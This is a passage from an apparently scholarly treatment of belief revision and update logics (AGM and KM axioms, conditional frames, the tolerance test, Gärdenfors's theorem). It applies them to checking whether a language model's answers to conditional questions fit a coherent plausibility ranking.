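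Axiom 2 is controversial when φ is new information, because it then requires the agent to believe whatever it hears. Bonanno quotes several critics who consider this too trusting. The objection does not apply to the conditional reading, where the agent only has to accept "if φ, then φ".

Axiom 5b has one exception, for antecedents that are true in no state of the frame. In the modal logic, Bonanno counts φ > ψ as true for any such φ, which is why several of the formulas include the clause ¬□¬φ. A model that accepts both "if the train is late, Ann misses the meeting" and "if the train is late, Ann makes the meeting" might therefore be treating a late train as impossible. Kraus and colleagues suggest that most people would dismiss the supposition "I am the Queen of England" in this way. But the model would then have to accept every conditional that begins "if the train is late", including "if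 the train is late, it is on time". If it doesn't, no frame can represent its answers.

Axiom 5a matters less. The frames give no suppositional set for a contradiction, so Bonanno adds the axiom by stipulation. A model's refusal to answer what would happen if a train were both late and not late is no reason to doubt that it has beliefs.

### Conditions that link different suppositions

An agent could satisfy all the axioms in the last group and still have beliefs about late trains that have little to do with its beliefs about late trains in the rain. Axioms 7 and 8 connect the two, but they don't hold in every frame, because the definition of f doesn't relate the states it selects for "late and raining" to those it selects for "late".

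Suppose that it is raining in one of the closest states where the train is late. By axiom 7, this state must stay in the pool when we suppose that the train is late and it is raining, because it already meets the stricter condition. By axiom 8, no new state can enter the pool. Together, the two axioms imply that if any state in pool(E) is also in F, then pool(E ∩ F) = pool(E) ∩ F.

Axiom 8 applies only if the agent has not rejected ψ on the supposition that φ. Kraus and colleagues' example of birds and penguins shows why. Someone who supposes that Tweety is a bird will accept that Tweety flies, and therefore that Tweety either is not a penguin or flies. They should not conclude that if Tweety is a bird and a penguin, Tweety flies. The axiom doesn't require this conclusion, because on the supposition that Tweety is a bird, they believe that Tweety is not a penguin.

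A model that breaks axiom 7 or 8 can still have a consistent, closed set of beliefs under each supposition, but we can't use its answers about one supposition to work out its answers about a more detailed one.

Axioms 3 and 4 are special cases of axioms 7 and 8. Replacing φ with the trivial sentence ⊤ turns axiom 7 into K∗ψ ⊆ (K∗⊤) + ψ. Since K∗⊤ = K under both the AGM and the KM axioms, this is axiom 3 with ψ as the supposition. Bonanno's *The logic of KM belief update* uses this argument to show that axiom 3 holds for update too. The same substitution turns axiom 8 into axiom 4, so any answers that break axiom 4 also break axiom 8.

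### How update differs from revision

KM axioms 0, 1, 3, 4 and 5 are the same as AGM axioms 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7. The following table gives three more KM axioms. In it, ∨ means "or" and ∪ combines two sets.

| KM axiom | Belief sets | Believed conditionals | Frame property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | If φ ∈ K, then K⋄φ = K | Bφ → (Bψ ↔ B(φ > ψ)) | If B(s) ⊆ E, then pool(E) = B(s) |
| 6 | If ψ ∈ K⋄φ and φ ∈ K⋄ψ, then K⋄φ = K⋄ψ | (¬□¬(φ ∧ ψ) ∧ B(φ > ψ) ∧ B(ψ > φ)) → (B(φ > χ) ↔ B(ψ > χ)) | If E ∩ F ≠ ∅, pool(E) ⊆ F and pool(F) ⊆ E, then pool(E) = pool(F) |
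| 7 | (K⋄φ) ∩ (K⋄ψ) ⊆ K⋄(φ ∨ ψ) | (¬□¬φ ∧ ¬□¬ψ ∧ B(φ > χ) ∧ B(ψ > χ)) → B((φ ∨ ψ) > χ) | pool(E ∪ F) ⊆ pool(E) ∪ pool(F) |

A model would break KM axiom 6 if it accepted "if Ann comes, Ben comes", "if Ben comes, Ann comes" and "if Ann comes, Cath comes", but not "if Ben comes, Cath comes". It would break KM axiom 7 if it accepted "if Ann comes, the party will be good" and "if Ben comes, the party will be good", but not "if at least one of Ann and Ben comes, the party will be good".

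KM axiom 8 is the requirement that update deals with each possible state separately. Bonanno leaves it out of the list because the frames already work this way. (The numbering varies, and *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* lists this requirement as the ninth postulate.)

The three axioms in the table all follow from the AGM axioms, but AGM axiom 4 does not follow from the KM axioms. The closest thing to it for update is KM axiom 2, which is weaker. To see this, suppose that the agent already believes E, so that B(s) ⊆ E. The states that B(s) and E share are then just B(s), and the frame property for axiom 4 keeps the pool inside B(s). By the property for axiom 3, the pool also includes all of B(s), so pool(E) = B(s), as KM axiom 2 requires. (A sentence in Bonanno's 2024 paper gets this implication the wrong way round, although the paper elsewhere correctly describes axiom 4 as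 the stronger.)

When the agent has no view about φ, AGM axiom 4 requires it to keep all its beliefs, while KM axiom 2 requires nothing. For example, the observer of the two rooms has no view about whether the light in Room B is on, so AGM axiom 4 requires the observer to accept "if the light in Room B is on, the light in Room A is on". That conditional fits the snapshot story but not the robot story.

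Answers that break axiom 4 may therefore come from a coherent agent that treats the antecedent as a change in the world. A questioner who finds such answers should test the update axioms before concluding that the model is incoherent. Under KM axiom 2, for example, supposing something the model already believes should still change nothing. If the model breaks that axiom too, update can't explain its answers.

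Katsuno and Mendelzon also proposed a stronger form of update, which replaces axioms 6 and 7 with a ninth axiom. The ninth axiom has the same form as AGM axiom 8 but applies only when K is complete, meaning the agent has a view about every sentence. Bonanno argues that we can drop this restriction, so that strong update differs from revision only in axiom 4, and the two agree about any supposition the agent disbelieves.

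But without the restriction, KM axiom 9 is AGM axiom 8, which gives axiom 4 when the first supposition is trivial. Strong update would then be the same as revision, and the observer in the robot story would break its axioms. The observer does satisfy axiom 9 as Katsuno and Mendelzon stated it. Bonanno's proof has a gap because it covers only those possible states whose closest φ-states include one where ψ is true. Other possible states can add new states to the pool, as s3 adds s4 in the robot story.

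With the restriction in place, strong update can differ from revision even on suppositions that the agent disbelieves. Suppose there is a third room, C, and the observer is certain that its light is off. The observer still believes that the lights in Rooms A and B match, and follows the fewest-changes rule. On the supposition that the light in Room C is on, the observer still believes that the other two lights match but has no view about whether they are on. Axiom 8 would then require the observer to accept that if the lights in Rooms B and C are on, so is the light in Room A. The observer does not accept this, because if A and B are both dark, the fewest changes that turn on the lights in B and C leave A dark.

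### The same conditions as rules for "normally"

Kraus and colleagues arrived at similar conditions by studying nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a person may withdraw a conclusion after learning more. For them, "if φ, normally ψ" means that φ is a good enough reason to believe ψ, with no reference to the closest states. They note that their work resembles conditional logic mainly in its formal rules. The correspondence between the rules is nevertheless close, leaving aside suppositions that are true in no state:

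| Rule | From these | Infer | Related axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | φ > ψ and φ > χ | φ > (ψ ∧ χ) | AGM 1 |
| Cut | φ > ψ and (φ ∧ ψ) > χ | φ > χ | AGM 1 and 7 |
| Or | φ > χ and ψ > χ | (φ ∨ ψ) > χ | KM 7 |
| Cautious Monotonicity | φ > ψ and φ > χ | (φ ∧ ψ) > χ | KM 6; AGM 5b and 8 |
| Rational Monotonicity | φ > χ, where the agent does not accept φ > ¬ψ | (φ ∧ ψ) > χ | AGM 8 |

Both kinds of monotonicity let an agent keep a conclusion it draws from supposing φ when it adds ψ to the supposition. Cautious Monotonicity requires that the agent already accept ψ on the supposition that φ, while Rational Monotonicity requires only that it not reject ψ on that supposition. In Kraus and colleagues' example of the cautious rule, if we expect rain tonight and expect the racehorse Fireball to win tomorrow, we should still expect Fireball to win if it rains.

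The Or rule follows from the revision axioms. Suppose an agent accepts χ given φ, and also given ψ. Since φ is equivalent to "(φ or ψ) and φ", axiom 7 implies that the agent accepts "not φ, or χ" on the supposition "φ or ψ". By the same argument, it accepts "not ψ, or χ" on that supposition. At least one of φ and ψ is true on this supposition, so the agent must also accept χ.

Kraus and colleagues consider an objection to Or that depends on reading the antecedent as "if all I know is φ". Imagine a sealed envelope containing a card. If I knew that the card was red, or knew that it was not, somebody must have opened the envelope. But knowing only that it is red or not red gives me no reason to think anyone has opened it. Kraus and colleagues reply that the words "I know that" belong in the antecedent. The combined antecedent is then "either I know that the card is red or I know that it is not",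 and if that is true, somebody has opened the envelope. For the same reason, a questioner should not ask a language model what would be true "if you knew that φ" when the test is about what would be true if φ.

The conditionals need not satisfy transitivity or contraposition. An agent may accept "if Tweety is a penguin, Tweety is a bird" and "if Tweety is a bird, Tweety flies" without accepting "if Tweety is a penguin, Tweety flies", so a test that penalizes a model for every failure of transitivity is too strict. Contraposition takes us from "if φ, then ψ" to "if not ψ, then not φ". Kraus and colleagues show that adding it to their basic rules would prevent any further supposition from overturning a conclusion.

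Conditionals do have to chain when they form a loop. If a model accepts "if Ann comes, Ben comes", "if Ben comes, Cath comes" and "if Cath comes, Ann comes", it must also accept "if Ann comes, Cath comes". Kraus and colleagues derive this rule from Or and their basic rules, so it applies to update as well as revision.

The rule for counting an answer as an endorsement can produce violations. Kraus and colleagues mention that Cut and Cautious Monotonicity both fail if accepting a conditional means only that the consequent's probability, given the antecedent, is above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 85%, the chance of rain is 90%, and Fireball has a 90% chance of winning in the rain but no chance in dry weather. Fireball's overall chance is then 81%. A model with these probabilities would endorse "it will rain" and "if it rains, Fireball will win" but not "Fireball will win", which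 breaks Cut for a trivially true first supposition. The model's probabilities are consistent, so the violation comes from treating 85% as full belief.

### An objection to Rational Monotonicity

Stalnaker objected to Rational Monotonicity with an example that adds the French composer Satie to Bizet and Verdi. If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, both might have been French or both Italian, but Satie would still have been French. Under that supposition, Verdi and Satie could also have been compatriots. So by Rational Monotonicity, if all three had been compatriots, Satie would have been French, and therefore all three would have been French. Yet it seems reasonable to say that they might all have been Italian.

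A defender of the rule can reply that we left open whether Verdi and Satie were compatriots, so the supposition that they were doesn't conflict with anything we had accepted and gives us no reason to change our minds about Satie. Making all three French also takes only one change, to Verdi's nationality, while making them all Italian takes two, to Bizet's and Satie's.

The reply works if we compare states by counting changes, but we could also reasonably call one state closer than another only if the changes needed to reach it are a proper part of those needed to reach the other. Changing Verdi is not part of changing Bizet and Satie, so neither outcome is closer, and both stay in the pool. Katsuno and Mendelzon allow both kinds of comparison. As Bonanno explains, their axioms 6 and 7 correspond to orderings that can leave two states unranked, while axiom 9 corresponds to orderings that rank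 every pair.

Matthew Ginsberg had proposed using conditional logic for nonmonotonic reasoning, and Kraus and colleagues also disagreed with him about whether Rational Monotonicity was desirable. They attributed the disagreement to the difference between asking what would be true in the closest states and asking what φ gives us good reason to believe. If a language model's answers include the claim that the three composers might all have been Italian, they violate AGM axiom 8, but they can still satisfy AGM axioms 1 to 7 and the basic axioms for update.

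## How can a finite set of answers be tested for a fitting model?

The axioms for revision cover every supposition, but a questioner can ask a language model about only some of them. The result is an answer table, a finite record of which conditionals the model endorses, rejects or leaves open. The test is whether at least one full revision function agrees with every entry.

It isn't enough to check the axioms against the answers in the table. Suppose there is only one key to an office, and a language model gives these answers:

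- If Ann or Ben has the key, Ben has it.
- If Ben or Cath has the key, Cath has it.
- If Ann or Cath has the key, it could be either of them.

No axiom rules these answers out directly. Axioms 7 and 8 compare a supposition with a more detailed version of it, and none of these three suppositions is a more detailed version of another. The trouble comes with a question nobody asked: who has the key if one of the three has it? If the model thought it could be Ann, axiom 7 would require it to think so on the supposition "Ann or Ben" too, but there it settled on Ben. It can't be Ben either, because on the supposition "Ben or Cath" the model settled on Cath. That leaves Cath. But then, by axiom 8, the model should also have settled on Cath when the choice was between Ann and Cath. So every possible answer to the fourth question breaks an axiom, and no full revision function fits the first three.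 (The example is a simpler version of one in Bonanno (2011), in *Belief Change in Branching Time*.)

### Ranking states by plausibility

Economists face a similar problem in revealed-preference theory, where they infer what people prefer from what they choose. They know which options a person had each time and what the person picked, and they test whether a single order of preference would explain all the choices. No order explains a shopper who picks pears over apples and cherries over pears, but is equally happy with apples or cherries.

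*Rational choice and AGM belief revision* (Bonanno, 2009) showed that the two problems have the same solution. *Credible Information, Allowable Information and Belief Revision* (Bonanno, 2019) explains that the menu becomes a piece of information, the items on it states, and the chosen items the states that the agent considers possible given the information. Preference becomes plausibility. The same mathematics works if the agent only supposes the information.

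The theorem is about partial revision functions, which give belief sets for only some suppositions. If there are finitely many states, a partial function extends to a full AGM function exactly when some ranking of the states by plausibility explains it. The ranking may contain ties, but it must compare every pair of states and be transitive. It explains the function if, for each supposition the function covers, the states the agent considers possible are the most plausible ones where the supposition is true.

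This suits answer tables because the suppositions can be any collection. Bonanno (2011), in *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part II*, notes that economists often place conditions on the collection of menus, for example that combining two menus always gives another menu in the collection. Bonanno drops such conditions and expects the collection to be small.

*Belief Change in Branching Time* gives a way to check the answers without looking for a ranking. If some of the suppositions can be arranged in a loop so that each one selects at least one state that the one before it allows, then any two neighbours in the loop must select the same states from their overlap. In the key example, "Ann or Ben", "Ann or Cath" and "Ben or Cath" form such a loop in that order. The first two overlap only in the state where Ann has the key. "Ann or Cath" selects that state but "Ann or Ben" doesn't, so the answers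 fail the test.

Every full AGM function also corresponds to a ranking of worlds by plausibility, a result that Chandler and Booth (2020), in *Revision by Conditionals*, credit to Grove and to Katsuno and Mendelzon. A world assigns true or false to each atomic sentence, meaning each sentence without "not", "and" or "or". The agent accepts φ > ψ when ψ is true in all the most plausible worlds where φ is true, and it currently believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds overall.

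With two atomic sentences there are 4 worlds and 75 ways to rank them (1 with a single layer, 14 with two, 36 with three and 24 with four), so we can check every ranking. For example, the observer of the two rooms who follows the belief-first rule believes that the lights match, and only 29 rankings give that belief. The observer has no view about whether the light in Room A is on, so both matching worlds must be in the bottom layer, which leaves 3 rankings. On the supposition that exactly one light is on, the observer has no view about which one it is, so the other two worlds must tie, which leaves one ranking.

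The observer in the robot story breaks axiom 4, so the observer's table fits none of the 75 rankings. A table that fits no ranking may therefore still fit the update axioms.

Three atomic sentences give 8 worlds and 545,835 rankings, which a computer can still check quickly. Four give 16 worlds and more than five quadrillion rankings, so larger tables need another method.

### The tolerance test

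Bonanno's theorem also assumes that we know everything the agent believes on each supposition covered, but a questioner usually knows only a few of the consequents. Ernest Adams found a condition that works with this partial information, and Goldszmidt and Pearl (2013) turned it into an algorithm in *Deciding Consistency of Databases Containing Defeasible and Strict Information*, a 1989 paper reissued online.

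A world verifies φ > ψ if φ and ψ are both true there, and falsifies it if φ is true and ψ is false. If φ is false, the world does neither. A set of conditionals tolerates φ > ψ if at least one world verifies φ > ψ and falsifies nothing in the set. The version of the test in Goldszmidt and Pearl (1996), in *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling*, goes in rounds:

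1. Start with all the conditionals that the model endorses.
2. Find every conditional that the current set tolerates.
3. If there are none, stop. The table fails.
4. Otherwise, remove them all from the set.
5. If the set is now empty, the table passes. If not, go back to step 2.

A failure proves that no ranking fits the conditionals left at the end. Suppose some ranking did fit them, and take one of the most plausible worlds where at least one of their antecedents is true. For each antecedent that is true in this world, no world that makes it true is more plausible, so the consequent must also be true here. The world therefore verifies at least one of the conditionals and falsifies none, so the set tolerates a conditional, which contradicts the failure.

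If the set passes the test, we can rank worlds by plausibility. We number the rounds from 1, and a world's rank is the number of the latest round that removed a conditional it falsifies, or 0 if it falsifies none. Worlds with lower ranks are more plausible. Suppose round 3 removed φ > ψ. Then some world verifies φ > ψ and falsifies only conditionals removed in rounds 1 and 2, if any, so its rank is at most 2. Every world that falsifies φ > ψ has rank 3 or higher. So ψ is true in all of the most plausible worlds where φ is true.

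Each attempt to find a suitable world is a satisfiability check, a test of whether some assignment of true and false makes a formula true. With n conditionals, the first round takes n checks, the second at most n − 1, and so on, for a total of at most n(n + 1)/2. A table of 100 endorsed conditionals needs at most 5,050 checks. No known method makes every satisfiability check fast, but Goldszmidt and Pearl point out that the checks are easy for Horn clauses, which include simple rules like "if it is raining and the train is late, Ann takes a taxi". In *Defeasible Conditionals using Answer Set Programming*, Dennison, Heyninck and Meyer (2026) present a program that sorts conditionals into the same layers and ran faster than InfOCF, an existing solver.

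### One table that passes and one that fails

Let b mean that Tweety is a bird, p that Tweety is a penguin, and f that Tweety flies. Suppose a language model endorses b > f, p > b and p > ¬f.

In round 1, the set tolerates b > f, because a flying bird that isn't a penguin verifies it and falsifies nothing. The set doesn't tolerate p > b, because verifying it requires a penguin that is a bird, which falsifies p > ¬f if it flies and b > f if it doesn't. The set doesn't tolerate p > ¬f either, because verifying it requires a flightless penguin, which falsifies b > f if it is a bird and p > b if it isn't. So round 1 removes only b > f.

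In round 2, a flightless penguin that is a bird verifies both of the remaining conditionals. The set is now empty, and the table has passed after five checks. It gives this ranking of the eight worlds:

| Rank | Worlds | Number of worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tweety is not a penguin, and is either a flying bird or not a bird | 3 |
| 1 | Tweety is a bird that doesn't fly, whether or not it is a penguin | 2 |
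| 2 | Tweety is a penguin that flies or is not a bird | 3 |

In the most plausible worlds where Tweety is a bird, which have rank 0, Tweety flies. In the most plausible world where Tweety is a penguin, which has rank 1, Tweety is a bird that doesn't fly. The ranking allows Tweety to be a penguin by treating penguins as exceptional birds, whereas the three answers imply that Tweety is not a penguin if we read them as material conditionals.

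This only works if "birds fly" allows exceptions. Goldszmidt and Pearl show that the set becomes inconsistent if the first conditional means that all birds fly. Kraus and colleagues treat fixed facts by deleting the worlds that violate them. If we delete the worlds where a bird doesn't fly, every penguin in the remaining worlds falsifies p > b or p > ¬f, so the set tolerates neither conditional.

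Now suppose that the model endorses p > b, b > p, p > f and b > ¬f. We can check each conditional in turn:

- To verify p > b or b > p, Tweety must be both a penguin and a bird. If Tweety flies, this falsifies b > ¬f, and if not, it falsifies p > f.
- To verify p > f, Tweety must be a flying penguin. It falsifies b > ¬f if it is a bird and p > b if it isn't.
- To verify b > ¬f, Tweety must be a flightless bird. It falsifies p > f if it is a penguin and b > p if it isn't.

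The set tolerates none of the four conditionals, so the table fails in round 1. It also fails under the update axioms. By KM axiom 6, an agent that accepts both p > b and b > p must believe the same things whether it supposes p or b, so on either supposition this model would have to believe both that Tweety flies and that it doesn't.

### Why "unsure" is not "no"

The test as described uses only endorsements. If a language model answers no to "If Tweety is a bird, does Tweety fly?", the table should record an endorsement of b > ¬f, the conditional that if Tweety is a bird, Tweety doesn't fly. If the model answers that it is unsure, it accepts neither b > f nor b > ¬f, so the table should record a rejection of each. In a ranking, Tweety then flies in some of the most plausible worlds where it is a bird, but not in others.

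Recording "unsure" as "no" can turn sensible answers into a contradiction. Suppose a model agrees with Lewis that if Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they would have been both French or both Italian, but answers "unsure" when asked which. If we record "not both French" and "not both Italian", the table fails, because no world makes all three consequents true.

It is also a mistake to record "unsure" as a blank, which should mean that the questioner didn't ask or couldn't get a usable answer. The model in the key example was unsure about Ann and Cath. If we leave that entry blank, the table passes, with Cath as the most plausible holder, then Ben, then Ann.

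A single rejection of φ > ψ, where φ is not a contradiction, can be tested by adding φ > ¬ψ to the endorsed conditionals and running the tolerance test again. If the larger set passes, some ranking accepts all the endorsed conditionals and φ > ¬ψ, and so rejects φ > ψ. If the larger set fails but the endorsed conditionals pass by themselves, every ranking that fits them accepts φ > ψ, so the rejection contradicts them.

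Several rejections may each pass this test even though no ranking fits them all. In Stalnaker's example with Satie, the speaker leaves open whether, if Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Verdi and Satie would have been too, and whether, if all three had been compatriots, Satie would have been French. Either answer is fine alone, but together they break axiom 8. If the endorsements pass and each rejection passes separately, the whole table still fits the update axioms, because the conditionals that follow from the endorsements satisfy those axioms and include none of the rejected ones.

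For revision, we can build the ranking one layer at a time. We start with all the worlds and remove any that falsify an endorsed conditional. Then we check each rejected conditional φ > ψ. If φ is true in some of the remaining worlds, and ψ is true in all of those φ-worlds, we remove them too. We repeat this check until it removes no more worlds. The remaining worlds form the most plausible layer. We then cross off every conditional whose antecedent is true somewhere in that layer, and build the next layer in the same way from the worlds not yet placed, using the conditionals that are left. If a layer comes out empty while there are still worlds to place, no ranking fits.

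In the key example, we can ignore the worlds where someone else has the key. The world where Ann has it falsifies the first answer, and the world where Ben has it falsifies the second. Only Cath's world is left, but the model rejected "if Ann or Cath has the key, Cath has it", so that world must be removed too, which leaves the layer empty. In *A note on the rational closure of knowledge bases*, Booth and Paris studied mixed sets of accepted and rejected conditionals and proved that if any ranking fits such a set, there is a simplest one that does.

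### Finding the answers that conflict

When the tolerance test fails, the conditionals left in the set are inconsistent, but some of them may not contribute to the conflict. Suppose we add "if Tweety is a penguin, Tweety has wings" to the table that failed. The test never removes it, because every world where Tweety is a penguin falsifies one of the other four conditionals.

Conditionals that aren't needed to produce the conflict can be removed by taking out one at a time and rerunning the test. A conditional stays out if the rest still fail without it, and goes back in if they pass. Once each conditional has been tried, taking out any of those that remain would remove the conflict. In this example, the procedure removes the wings conditional and keeps the other four.

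This finds a conflict that we can't reduce, but the table may contain a smaller one. We can find the smallest by testing single conditionals, then every pair, then every set of three, and so on, stopping at the first failure. A table of 20 conditionals has 190 pairs, 1,140 sets of three and 4,845 sets of four, so this is practical if the conflict is small.

A conflict among fewer conditionals is also harder to reconcile with coherent probabilities. Goldszmidt and Pearl's proof implies that if a set of n conditionals tolerates none of its members, at least one of them has a probability of no more than 1 − 1/n, given its antecedent. For the four conditionals about Tweety, that limit is 75%. If a model endorses only conditionals to which it gives a probability of at least 85%, coherent probabilities can produce a conflict among seven endorsements, but not among six or fewer. For example, in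 a fair raffle with seven tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has about an 86% chance of losing, so the model could endorse "this ticket will lose" for every ticket, although they can't all lose.

### What a pass shows

If a table passes, at least one ranking agrees with every answer in it, and by Bonanno's representation theorem some revision frame does too. This doesn't show that the language model contains anything like that ranking or has beliefs. Someone could make up a ranking of a few hundred worlds and write a short program that looks up answers in it. The program would pass every test, but few people would say it had beliefs.

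Small tables are also easy to pass by luck. Suppose we ask about every pair in a group, "If one of these two has the key, which one is it?", and a system picks at random between the first person, the second person and "unsure". The chance that some ranking fits its answers depends on the size of the group:

| People | Questions | Possible tables | Tables that a ranking fits | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
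| 3 | 3 | 27 | 13 | 48% |
| 4 | 6 | 729 | 75 | 10% |
| 5 | 10 | 59,049 | 541 | 0.9% |
| 6 | 15 | 14,348,907 | 4,683 | 0.03% |

The choice of questions matters as much as their number. If no two suppositions can be true together, as with "the train arrives at nine" and "the train arrives at ten", the answers pass as long as those under each supposition are consistent with it and with each other. A language model that endorses everything will pass any table of conditionals without negations, however long, because they are all true in a world where every atomic sentence is true. It fails if the questioner also asks whether Tweety stays on the ground.

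## What do the conditionals leave undetermined?

Even if an answer table passes every test so far, one can object that we seem to have assumed that the language model has beliefs in order to find out what they are. Each entry records a conditional that we take the model to believe, and Bonanno's definition of a suppositional set also starts from conditionals that the agent believes.

### The circularity objection

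Someone who doubts that a model believes anything can object that its yes to "If the light in Room B is on, is the light in Room A on?" is only an answer, and no more shows a belief than an answer to a direct question about Room A would. If a yes were enough to show belief in a conditional, it would also be enough to show belief in a plain sentence, and we could find K by asking direct questions.

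Chandler and Booth note that, given the AGM axioms, an agent believes ψ exactly when "if ⊤, then ψ" is one of its conditional beliefs. We can therefore recover K from the conditionals by supposing something trivial, but this doesn't help, because asking "If it is either raining or not raining, is the shop open?" is just a roundabout way of asking whether the shop is open. Anything that makes the direct answer unreliable, such as a leading prompt, will probably affect this one too.

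We could try to define belief in a conditional by what the agent does. On the account in *Conditionals*, someone believes "if φ, then ψ" if they are disposed to conclude ψ from φ. A questioner could look for this disposition by observing which conclusions a model draws from which premises. But inference in this sense leads from one belief to another, and someone who thinks the model merely produces text will say that it only goes from one sentence to another.

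A better reply is that we can't use conditionals without attributing beliefs, but we can use conditionals to test a hypothesis about what those beliefs are. The two-rooms example has four states, so if a model's answers to direct questions are consistent and closed, they give one of 15 belief sets, one for each non-empty set of states. All 15 are coherent, so no such answers could count against the hypothesis that the model has beliefs about the lights.

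Now suppose the questioner asks about every sentence under each of the 15 suppositions that are true in some state. Even if the answers under each supposition are closed and consistent and include the supposition, there are 26,254,935 possible patterns. Only 75 of them satisfy the AGM axioms, so a model whose answers satisfy them has passed a test it could easily have failed.

The conditionals also carry information that K does not. Suppose an observer believes that the lights match but has no view about whether they are on. Three rankings of the states are then possible, and they differ on which light would be on if exactly one were. Chandler and Booth point out that under the AGM axioms two agents can have the same beliefs but different conditional beliefs, and they report a wide consensus that ruling this out would be too restrictive.

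This reply should satisfy someone who accepts that a model may have beliefs and wants to know which ones. It won't persuade someone who denies that models have any, because a program that looks up its answers in a stored ranking would pass the same test. The reply also assumes that the model's answers reflect its beliefs rather than its goals.

### Doing without a belief relation

If believing ψ amounts to believing "if ⊤, then ψ", a frame may not need a separate belief relation. The logic of Giordano, Gliozzi and Olivetti (2005) has none, and treats f(w, ⊤) as the set of states the agent considers possible at w.

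Giordano and colleagues also require a conditional to be true at w exactly when it is true at every state the agent considers possible there. This removes the difference between a conditional being true and the agent believing it. They further require every consistent sentence to be true somewhere in the frame, whereas Bonanno allows small frames that leave some possibilities out.

Bonanno is right that this agent cannot have false beliefs, because the axioms ensure that the agent considers w possible at every state w. In the two-rooms example, the actual state is s1, where only the light in Room A is on. Since f(s1, ⊤) must contain s1, the observer could not believe that the lights match. Weak centring would have the same effect if we dropped B from Bonanno's frames and read belief from f. This is a serious drawback for anyone studying language models, because one reason to find out what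 a model believes is to tell a lie from an honest mistake.

Bonanno also objects to the requirement that all the states the agent considers possible have the same closest states. This objection matters less to a questioner, because the requirement doesn't affect which simple conditionals an agent can believe.

### Different selection functions with the same answers

Suppose a machine holds one red ball and one white ball, and releases one of them when someone presses a button. Nobody has pressed it yet, and a customer considers two states possible: t1, where the red ball is at the front, and t2, where the white one is. Let e mean that someone presses the button, and p that a red ball comes out. The states where e is true are u, where the red ball comes out, and v, where the white one does.

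If the customer thinks that the machine always releases the front ball, then t1 leads to u and t2 leads to v:

f(t1, ‖e‖) = {u} and f(t2, ‖e‖) = {v}

If the customer thinks that the machine shakes the balls first, so that either might come out, the two outcomes are tied from both starting points:

f(t1, ‖e‖) = f(t2, ‖e‖) = {u, v}

In both cases the pool is {u, v}. If e and p are the only atomic sentences, and the two selection functions agree on all other conditions, the customer accepts the same conditionals either way. They accept neither e > p nor e > ¬p, but they accept that if someone presses the button, a red ball will come out or it won't.

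The same thing can happen in any frame, because f affects what the agent accepts only through the pool. For each condition, we can make every state in B(s) select the whole pool. The new selection function still meets Bonanno's three conditions, and the agent at s believes the same conditionals as before. Bonanno proves both representation theorems by building frames like this, where all the states the agent considers possible select the same states. Even the answers in the robot story fit such a frame, if s2 and s3 both select {s2, s4}. Giordano and colleagues' logic still can't represent them, but that is because it is a logic of revision and the answers violate AGM axiom 4.

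In the ball machine, there are seven ways for t1 and t2 to select from u and v so that the pool is {u, v}. A complete set of answers to simple conditionals doesn't determine which of the seven is right, but it does determine every suppositional belief set, because those sets depend only on the pools. So someone who only wants to know what a model believes on the supposition that φ doesn't need to know f. If the answers also satisfy the AGM axioms and there are finitely many atomic sentences, they fix the ranking of worlds by plausibility. To compare two worlds, we take a sentence true only in those two and see which of them the agent still considers possible when supposing it.

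What the questioner misses is whether the customer thinks that the facts already settle which ball would come out. To find out, they can ask about two conditionals joined by "or":

(e > p) ∨ (e > ¬p)

In English, this is "Either a red ball would come out if someone pressed the button, or no red ball would come out if someone pressed it." If the machine releases the front ball, the first half is true at t1 and the second half is true at t2, so the customer believes the whole sentence. If the machine shakes the balls, f selects both u and v, so neither half is true at either state and the customer believes the sentence is false. Bonanno's modal logic includes sentences of this kind, although it doesn't allow one conditional inside another.

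If the customer believes the sentence, only two of the seven possibilities remain. Either t1 leads to u and t2 to v, or t1 leads to v and t2 to u. On Stalnaker's version of the theory, the sentence rules nothing out, because there is always a single closest state and so one half or the other must be true. A language model might also misread the sentence as "If someone pressed the button, a red ball would come out or it wouldn't", which is trivially true.

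A questioner with a larger vocabulary could ask a simpler question: "If someone had pressed the button, would a red ball have come out exactly if one had been at the front?" The customer who thinks the machine shakes the balls would not answer yes. But we can still replace each state's selection with the whole pool, however large the vocabulary, so simple conditionals never determine f completely.

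The conditionals also don't determine what the agent believes about its own beliefs. Under Bonanno's definition of a frame, an agent can consider a state possible even if its beliefs would be different in that state. Two further conditions on B would rule this out, but none of his results depends on them. The method therefore doesn't require a language model to know what it believes.

### Gärdenfors's theorem

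To use sentences like (e > p) ∨ (e > ¬p), we have to treat conditionals as something an agent can believe. The obvious next step would be to put them in K along with everything else, using the rule that Gärdenfors took from Ramsey's suggestion:

φ > ψ ∈ K if and only if ψ ∈ K∗φ

Applying the rule to every belief set the agent might have causes a problem, because the rule then implies monotonicity, the principle that if a belief set K is contained in a belief set H, then K∗φ ⊆ H∗φ for every φ. To see why, suppose ψ is in K∗φ. By the rule, φ > ψ is in K, and therefore also in H. By the rule again, ψ is in H∗φ.

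Gärdenfors showed that monotonicity conflicts with the AGM axioms. Lindström's *The Ramsey Test and the Indexicality of Conditionals* illustrates the proof with someone who at first has no view about the weather in two Swedish towns. Let r mean that it is raining in Uppsala, and n that it is snowing in Lund. G is the belief set this person would have after learning only r, H after learning only n, and K after learning both. It seems natural to assume that G ⊆ K and H ⊆ K, since a person who learns both facts has learned more and has no reason to give anything up.

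Now let φ be the supposition that r and n are not both true.

1. In G, the person has no view about n, so they have not ruled out φ. By axiom 4, they keep all their beliefs when they suppose φ, so r ∈ G∗φ.
2. In H, the person has no view about r, so by the same reasoning n ∈ H∗φ.
3. Since G ⊆ K and H ⊆ K, monotonicity puts both r and n in K∗φ.
4. By axiom 2, φ is in K∗φ as well.
5. But r, n and φ cannot all be true, so K∗φ is inconsistent. This breaks axiom 5b, because φ is not a contradiction.

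The rule and the axioms can therefore both hold only if the agent could never have three belief sets related in this way. Logicians call such cases trivial because they exclude even an agent who might learn about the weather in two towns. Gärdenfors concluded that we must give up either the Ramsey rule or axiom 4, which he called the preservation condition.

Lindström blames the assumption that G and H are both part of K. The assumption holds for the person's beliefs about the weather, but not for the conditionals they accept. Someone who believes only that it is raining in Uppsala will accept "if r and n are not both true, r is", and someone who believes only that it is snowing in Lund will accept "if r and n are not both true, n is". A person who believes both r and n cannot accept both conditionals, because to suppose that r and n are not both true, they have to give up at least one of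 them.

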